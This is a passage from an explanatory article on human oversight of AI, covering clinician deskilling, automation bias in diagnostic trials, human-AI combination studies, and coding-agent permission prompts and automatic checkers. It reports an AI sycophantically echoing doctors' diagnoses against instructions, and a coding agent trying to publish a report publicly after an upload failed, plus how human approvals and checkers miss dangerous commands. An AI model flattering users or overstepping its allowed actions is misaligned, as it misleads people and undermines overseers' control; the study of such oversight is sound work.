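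The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on a machine.

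However, the software was not the only change that winter. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each bowel inspection took. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had been examined.

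Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. It was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, a change small enough to be chance. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference between them. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed over the same period, so the doctors do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths.

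On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without any help a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI had only weakened their unaided performance, the detection rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. The doctors may have begun looking less carefully whether or not the AI was on. Alternatively, the patients or the working conditions may have changed, in which case the software did not cause all of the drop on days without AI.

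Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They add that this could have distorted the trials that favour AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups may have been doing worse than usual.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, it seems more likely that the doctors' habits of looking changed than that they forgot what an adenoma looks like. They had used the software for only about three months and still did nearly half of their examinations without it, whereas Bainbridge's operators became novices again after years of monitoring. An earlier experiment also found that doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was marking growths. The distinction matters because a habit can recover within weeks of turning the AI off, while a lost skill may need retraining.

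### Japan and Norway

A later study in Japan found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, comparing 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and the same number without. In the rooms without AI, detection did not fall, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved further. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed the result but noted that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

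*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

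| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while the AI was on. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its own starting point when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The patients in the last phase were older, so the 36.3% is not good evidence of a lasting gain. The confidence intervals are consistent with a modest loss in either group, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. However, some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

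The Norwegian and Polish results can both be true, because the researchers measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which fits the idea of a changed habit. The experienced Norwegians may also have shown no decline because they had never relied on the software, which did not improve their results even when it was on. And the Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where AI helps most and where a decline might appear first.

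There is little evidence so far that a few months with AI permanently damage a doctor's skill. The evidence that doctors detect less without AI during periods when they regularly use it comes from one Polish study, whose result has serious rival explanations. This is still the situation hospitals should worry about, because if a clinic's AI fails, its doctors need to work well without it that same day. None of these studies followed a doctor who learned the job with AI from the first examination.

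### Keeping the skill

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to guard against loss of skill. If the drop in the Polish doctors' detection was real, time without AI is not enough by itself to prevent it. They already worked without AI on many days, far more often than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice, and their detection still fell. The Japanese doctors also had AI in only half of their rooms, and their detection held up.

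How doctors use that time may matter more. On an ordinary day without AI, a doctor who misses a growth gets no sign of it. Practice would be more useful if the doctor examined a recording first and then saw the AI's marks, because each disagreement would show either a miss or a false alarm. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying a related idea, "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept a suggestion. They also want trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI in random order.

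The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) recommends that doctors become competent in standard procedures before they use AI, and that hospitals keep monitoring their performance afterwards. This is sensible expert advice, but it has not been tested. The same is true of the measures that lung specialists from ten countries endorsed in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, which surveyed opinions and did not measure skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the curriculum and on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told *Nature* that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now" (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

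Monitoring individual doctors is difficult. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 examinations done without AI before the change and as many after it. The Polish doctors did about 42 each in the three months before the AI arrived. At that pace, collecting the second 820 for one doctor would take nearly five years. A hospital can get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but the average may hide one person's decline. With mammograms, it could instead test every radiologist on the same set of old images, with known outcomes and many more cancers than usual. Colonoscopy is less suited to such a test because finding an adenoma also depends on how the doctor moves the camera.

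Some doctors think the worry about lost skills is exaggerated. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without open surgery. Medicine has dropped many skills this way, and patients have benefited.

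Chehade's surgeons could give up the old skill because a new technique did the same job. A radiologist who is the only person to read a low-scoring mammogram has no such replacement, because she has to recognise cancer that the software scored too low, without a mark to guide her.

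## Diagnosis experiments: what doctors do when the AI is wrong

The Swedish mammography trial tested software that worked. To learn what doctors do when an AI fails, researchers have to make one fail on purpose, which they can do safely only with recordings and written cases. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, notes that keeping a human in the loop assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, and that they don't always do so.

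### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 people classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors, though Schlicker and colleagues describe them as physicians.

The participants wore headphones, could replay each sound as often as they liked, and saw two visual displays of it. They also received a recommendation, "normal" or "abnormal", from what they believed was an AI with 96% accuracy in validation tests, but the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the display of a different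 recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first and could then revise their answer. Requiring an initial answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which Budzyń and colleagues wanted to study in colonoscopy.

Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they followed the AI's wrong advice 42% of the time. The researchers also recorded the answers that the group that judged first gave before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those unaided answers got no worse over the four blocks, and from the second block on they were better than the answers people gave with the AI's help.

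Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had. Anyone who had fully understood the problem could have scored 100% in the last block by reversing every recommendation.

Judging first did not help, although the researchers had predicted it would. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in one block could be due to chance, so this is not good evidence that judging first does harm.

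### Why people doubted themselves

A little arithmetic helps to explain these results. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about a share a of the recordings, the AI is right about a share r, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in a share

a(1 − r) + r(1 − a)

of cases. If a is 75% (an invented figure), the doctor disagrees with a 90% reliable AI on 3 recordings in 10. When the AI's reliability drops to 60%, they disagree on 4.5 in 10. Over a single block of ten, this is hard to tell from bad luck. Only in the last block, with 7.5 disagreements in 10, does the failure become obvious.

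A disagreement also doesn't show who is wrong, and the participants received no feedback. Someone who believes that the AI is 96% accurate should conclude that it is right in a disagreement with odds of

r(1 − a) : a(1 − r) = 0.24 : 0.03,

or 8 to 1. On that belief, changing the answer is sensible. But if the AI's true reliability has fallen to 60%, the odds are 2 to 1 in the doctor's favour. Forming an opinion first makes the disagreement plainer without changing these odds, which may be why it was no protection.

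Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated their confidence after every classification, from 1 ("not confident at all") to 5 ("absolutely confident"). After every fifth recording, they also rated the statement "I trust the system" from 1 to 5. Over the four blocks, average confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and average trust from 3.40 to 3.03. Confidence fell sooner than trust. The group that judged first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question themselves instead of the AI, though they call this interpretation tentative.

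### Measuring trust

The ratings also show that a questionnaire can be a poor measure of reliance. When the AI went from 90% right to always wrong, the average trust rating changed by about a third of a point, ending at "neutral". Lee and See distinguish trust as an attitude from reliance as behaviour, and here doctors whose average trust rating was neutral still followed wrong advice in 42% of cases.

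Trust ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners an AI that explained its diagnoses of lung disease in four formats. Average trust was 4.17 out of 5 for highlighted text and 3.02 for tables, but the format did not significantly affect how often the doctors were right.

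People's stated opinions of an AI may not predict how they use it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which 105 physicians were asked how reliable they had found the AI and what they thought of AI in general. Neither opinion had a significant effect on how often they gave patients a treatment or on how strongly the AI's labels influenced them.

Behaviour is therefore a better measure, but a single rate of agreement is not enough. A doctor who follows a 90% reliable AI nine times out of ten may be rejecting only its wrong answers or rejecting answers at random. To tell which, researchers need to know how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often when it is wrong. Hospitals rarely learn either in time, so most of the evidence comes from artificial cases with known answers.

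### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals define in advance what counts as successful oversight. The standard could be that the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the doctor would without AI. In the first block, the participants scored 81%, below the AI's 90%. In the later blocks, they scored well above the AI but below unaided performance.

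Almost any doctor can outperform a broken AI or, with help from a very good AI, match their own unaided score, so each standard is too easy to meet under some conditions. A hospital that cares about patients in both situations should want the doctor and the AI together to do at least as well as the better of the two working alone.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of what the participants were worth as a safeguard. Compare an AI working alone, which scores 90% on normal days and 0% on broken days, with the supervised AI, which scores 81% and 58%. If q is the share of broken days, supervision pays on average when

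58q > 9(1 − q),

that is, when the AI is broken on more than about one day in eight. Nobody would keep using such a machine. This estimate comes from a laboratory task and a sample with many students, and it treats a missed heart murmur and a false alarm as equally bad, so it doesn't justify dismissing the doctors. But it shows that a supervisor can be a real help in a breakdown and still cost more than they save if they lower accuracy a little every day. Most of the benefit would come from noticing the breakdown and switching the AI off, which few participants were in a position to do.

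### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

Training is an obvious remedy. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, recruited in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what AI models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

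Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. For the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

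The 14-point loss understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the flawed group was correct. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, the loss was about 40 points for those who did. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't rule out that the training helped somewhat, but the trained doctors still scored much lower when given flawed advice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

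Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source would have this effect. The trial cannot rule this out, because Qazi and colleagues did not give another group the same errors attributed to a colleague or a textbook. If people tend to accept any plausible error, teaching them to distrust AI in particular won't help much. But the objection offers little reassurance about oversight. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch an AI's mistakes needs them to resist wrong information, whatever their reason for accepting it. A faulty AI can also give the same wrong advice in every clinic that uses it, while a colleague's wrong opinion usually affects one patient.

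Experience may protect doctors against wrong AI suggestions better than a course does. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, but few of those participants had much experience and most were not heart specialists.

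### A doctor's opinion, an AI's opinion, and a comparison

In all these experiments, the researchers had invented the faults. Doctors can also get little or no benefit from an AI that is usually right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to an AI model scored 76% on a set of written cases and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

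Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases but changed how doctors and AI worked together. They wrote detailed instructions for a version of GPT-4 so that the doctor and the AI would each assess the case. The AI then listed all the suggested diagnoses in a table, showing who had proposed each one and the points for and against it. The doctor could discuss the table with the AI before giving a final answer.

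Seventy American clinicians took part. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI gives its opinion first | 85% |
| AI gives its opinion second | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% (median about 90%) |

Doctors did significantly better with either way of using the AI than with conventional resources. Neither way beat the AI alone, though the differences were not significant. The AI's score is based on only 30 answers, five for each case.

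Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the new way of working, because the cases, the scoring and the AI's performance were about the same. This is plausible but not certain, because doctors were also more used to such tools by the time of the new trial. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% also comes from the doctors who answered before they saw the AI's opinion. When they revised their answers, they were seeing the case a second time, and some people improve on a second look without help.

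When the AI gave the second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a doctor would act on, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). Yet almost all the doctors in both groups agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. As with the heart sounds, doctors' confidence is a poor guide to whether the advice has helped.

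The AI's opinion was also less independent than the design intended. Everett and colleagues compared the doctor's and the AI's lists of diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when it had already received the doctor's answers, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage.

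This drift is a serious problem for a second opinion. A doctor who has overlooked a disease may take the AI's support for the other diagnoses as confirmation, although the AI is partly repeating what the doctor told it. A simple remedy, in principle, is for the software to run the AI on the case alone, store the result, and reveal it only after the doctor has answered. This would make the AI's view independent of the doctor's without relying on the AI to ignore something it has already processed.

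Participants in the trial mostly received good advice, so moving their answers towards the AI's usually improved them. The trial did not test what happens when the AI fails. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors also moved towards the AI's answers, and their own answers got worse. Both results are consistent with people adopting advice that seems credible, without much ability to tell whether it is good.

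### Does a person improve on the AI?

Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, in medicine and elsewhere. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 of them. All had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g, which is approximately

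g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

with a correction that matters mainly for small samples. The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary. If it is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the pair scored 2.3 points lower than the comparison.

On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they were less accurate than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

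In one of the experiments, people had to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time by itself. They would have scored 73% by accepting all its answers, so their overrides must have ruined four more answers per hundred than they corrected. For example, they might have corrected 6 of the AI's 27 mistakes and ruined 10 of its 73 right answers. If the standard deviation were 10 points, a figure invented for illustration, g would be +1.4 compared with people alone and −0.4 compared with the AI alone. A company selling the AI could report only the +1.4 without saying anything false.

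The same researchers also had people classify pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. For every hundred pictures, people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at the task than the AI are also better at judging when to believe it. Across all the experiments, the average effect of working together was +0.46 when people alone did better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI alone did better.

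This is a problem for anyone who wants to control a very capable AI by having a person approve its answers. As the AI improves at a task, the person has less to add and becomes a worse judge of when to intervene. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* draws the same conclusion for doctors, that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.

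The experiments in the 2024 analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of them tested much simpler systems than people use now. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. This might have meant that people were getting better at working with AI, or that the newer systems were easier to work with.

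A much larger synthesis gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported in *AutoAnalysis* on 420 papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the results will change as the agents add new studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 54 of the experiments had measured the AI by itself. The results vary so much between experiments that neither average is a good prediction for a particular clinic.

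One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes successful collaboration to a skill that includes getting useful answers from the AI, checking them for errors and relying on them to the right degree. A more general clue comes from *AutoAnalysis*, in which pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as they partly do in MASAI. In most of the older experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

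Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a human-AI pair may be preferable even if it is slightly less accurate on average, provided the person prevents rare but very serious errors. This is a good argument, but it needs evidence that the person catches those errors. In the heart-sound experiment, participants caught little more than half of the AI's errors when it was always wrong.

### Remedies for misplaced trust

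Doctors can fail to learn how far to trust an AI even when feedback lets them check whether it was right, as two experiments by Vinas and colleagues show. Physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, and after each decision the physician saw whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In one, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless.

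The physicians mostly believed the labels. When the drug was useless, they gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47 for the rest, although the correct rating for both was 0.

Part of the problem was that the physicians' own decisions determined what they saw. A typical physician treated about 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, saw about 16 of them recover, and had only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. The recoveries made the drug seem effective and the AI seem accurate. The researchers concede that the physicians also had some reason to defer to the AI, since the disease was invented and the AI was their only source of information about it. Still, the result suggests that showing doctors their patients' outcomes is not enough. Feedback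 would be easier to use if it showed directly how often the AI had been right, including when the doctor had not followed it.

There is better evidence for warnings about individual answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them on 72 physicians trained to use AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the earlier trial, three of ChatGPT's six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light next to each recommendation.

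According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's color depended on how confident three AI models from different companies were, on average, in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

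This is an encouraging result for a simple addition to the screen. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both. Other models may also detect errors planted by a researcher more easily than the mistakes AI models make naturally, which several models may share. One of the three models judging the advice was the same version of ChatGPT that had written it. If all three are confident in a wrong answer, the green light will make it more convincing.

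In the 2024 analysis, by contrast, displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference, possibly because a model's confidence adds little information if it is about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. A rating that comes partly from other models is closer to independent evidence.

Explanations have the same weakness. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians used a systematically biased AI. The clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from explanations either. In *AutoAnalysis*, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI's output came with explanations, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in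 other ways.

Chu and colleagues found that some explanation formats were quicker to use or inspired more trust than others. The study is weak evidence on whether explanations help with errors, because every participant received an explanation and accuracy was above 95% with all four formats. It does show that a designer who chooses the format doctors trust most may get more trust without better diagnoses.

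An explanation can expose an error if it contains something the doctor can check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI wrote that a patient had a fever. A participant pointed out that the temperature in the case notes was only 99.6 °F, and the AI withdrew the claim. A statement such as "the heart sound is abnormal because it contains a murmur" is much less useful to someone who can't hear a murmur, because checking it is the same task as making the diagnosis.

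Having doctors judge first has worked no better than explanations in these trials, and it did not help with the heart sounds. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their opinion first scored about the same overall as those who saw the AI's opinion first, and nearly 9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. That comparison is biased against judging first, because the AI had received the doctors' answers and was no longer independent. But neither trial supports making it a general rule to improve accuracy. It may still be worth the extra time as practice, if it helps doctors keep their skill.

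Those first answers can also let someone other than the doctor watch for AI failures. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction, because they can track the AI's results across many patients. But tracking only the share of cases the AI labels abnormal can miss a failure. In the heart-sound experiment, every block of ten recordings contained 5 abnormal ones, and the AI labelled 6, 7, 6 and 5 as abnormal in successive blocks. A hospital that monitored only this share would have seen nothing unusual in the block where every answer was wrong.

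Doctors' unaided answers would have revealed the failure. Assuming the same hypothetical 75% accuracy as above, the 24 doctors would have disagreed with the AI on about 72 of their 240 judgments in the first block and about 180 in the last. A single doctor who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI may doubt her own hearing, but a hospital that sees the same pattern in all 24 has good reason to switch the AI off and test it.

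## Coding agents: approving commands, reading plans and following the work

The doctors in these experiments judged finished answers. A software developer working with a coding agent also has to judge dozens or hundreds of the agent's individual actions a day, before there is finished work to review.

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. Suppose a developer types "the invoice page shows the wrong date, please fix it". The agent searches the project for the code that handles dates, reads several files, edits two of them and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, it uses the error message to try another fix. Much of this happens through commands, short lines of text that make the computer run a program, delete a folder, install a component or send data over the network. The agent often has the developer's access rights, so it can delete whatever the developer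 can. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used coding agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

A permission prompt puts the developer in the loop for a single action. The agent shows a command and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. For example, an agent fixing a date in a program may ask to delete a folder called "build" so that it can rebuild the program. This is normally harmless, because the folder holds only files that the computer can produce again. But the prompt shows only the command. To be sure the deletion is safe, the developer also has to know that nobody has stored anything else in the folder, that the command affects no other folder, and that rebuilding is a sensible step towards fixing the date.

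*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line. The products use more informative displays, such as a comparison of old and new code, for file edits and whole plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt had shown users a command but not what it would do to their files.

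### Why people stop reading the prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

Their settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had switched off the permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of the command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those who had wrote at least one rule that allowed almost anything. Anthropic and many researchers call the underlying problem approval fatigue.

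The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to change and how. The two rejection rates measure different things, because a developer may reject a safe plan just to get a different design but seldom has a reason to reject a safe command. Still, users who reject two plans in five must be reading many of them. Plans also come up less often than commands, and they concern questions the developer has an opinion on.

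A survey by researchers with no product to sell supports the same conclusion. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%).

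Developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not much more careful about approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a gap in their oversight, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code they later review.

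Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate their vigilance, so the true rates of unreviewed approval may be higher.

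### One dangerous command

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

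The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic checker, which is also software based on an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company reported how far the two overlapped, which gives the whole picture:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
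| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the checker and the person had both guarded the same computer, they would have caught 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The checker alone caught 89.0%, so the person added 0.6 percentage points. More than a thousand people had to answer prompts throughout a session to make those six catches.

People also stopped fewer of the commands the checker missed than their own catch rate would suggest. If their successes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have stopped 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16. The two tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some were harder for both to recognise as dangerous. This overlap made human review less useful as a second safeguard.

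Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. Even early in a session, they stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may reflect differences between testers, if the fastest clickers were also the ones who reached 50 prompts. The commands were clearly dangerous, so most testers who approved them early on had probably not read them, and may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work.

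The experiment has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a month of work might look harder. Anthropic sells Claude Code, gains when customers let it run for longer, and designed both the checker and the prompts it was compared with. A prompt that explained the effect of each command might have raised the human score. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and a real mistake by an agent would usually be subtler than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. So the 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to any particular team. But the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that better motivation alone is unlikely to close it.

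### When software judges the single steps

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the checker, called "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other apps. The checker examines actions before they happen and lets the safe ones go ahead. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

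In one case inside the company, an agent was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. A person who saw only the command might well have approved it, since sharing the report was the task.

The checker also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an earlier evaluation in which the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The checker also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. Anthropic called the checker a poor substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high, and in August the company still advised customers to review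 major changes to live systems themselves. This advice is good only if reviewing means more than clicking through prompts. There is no reason to expect the 13.6% from the experiment when one person has time to think about one important change.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged as suspicious. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

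Whether a developer who uses such a checker still controls the agent depends on which of the four powers is meant. The developer still sets the goal and reviews the result. They or their employer can also set boundaries, for example by listing the company systems that the agent may treat as trusted and the actions that it may never take. For single steps, however, the checker now does the checking that the developer used to do, and the developer has moved from in the loop to on the loop.

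For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A typical session had about four instructions from the user, each leading to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading all of that output at 250 words a minute would take nearly 40 minutes per session, and code takes longer to read than prose.

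This is the kind of control a client has over a builder. The client chooses the kitchen and the builder decides where to run the pipes. It works as long as the client can inspect the kitchen and have mistakes fixed. Software is often well suited to this because developers can run the program to see whether it works, and can normally restore an earlier version of their code if the agent spoils something. But restoring old code does not bring back a customer database the agent has deleted, or make a published password secret again.

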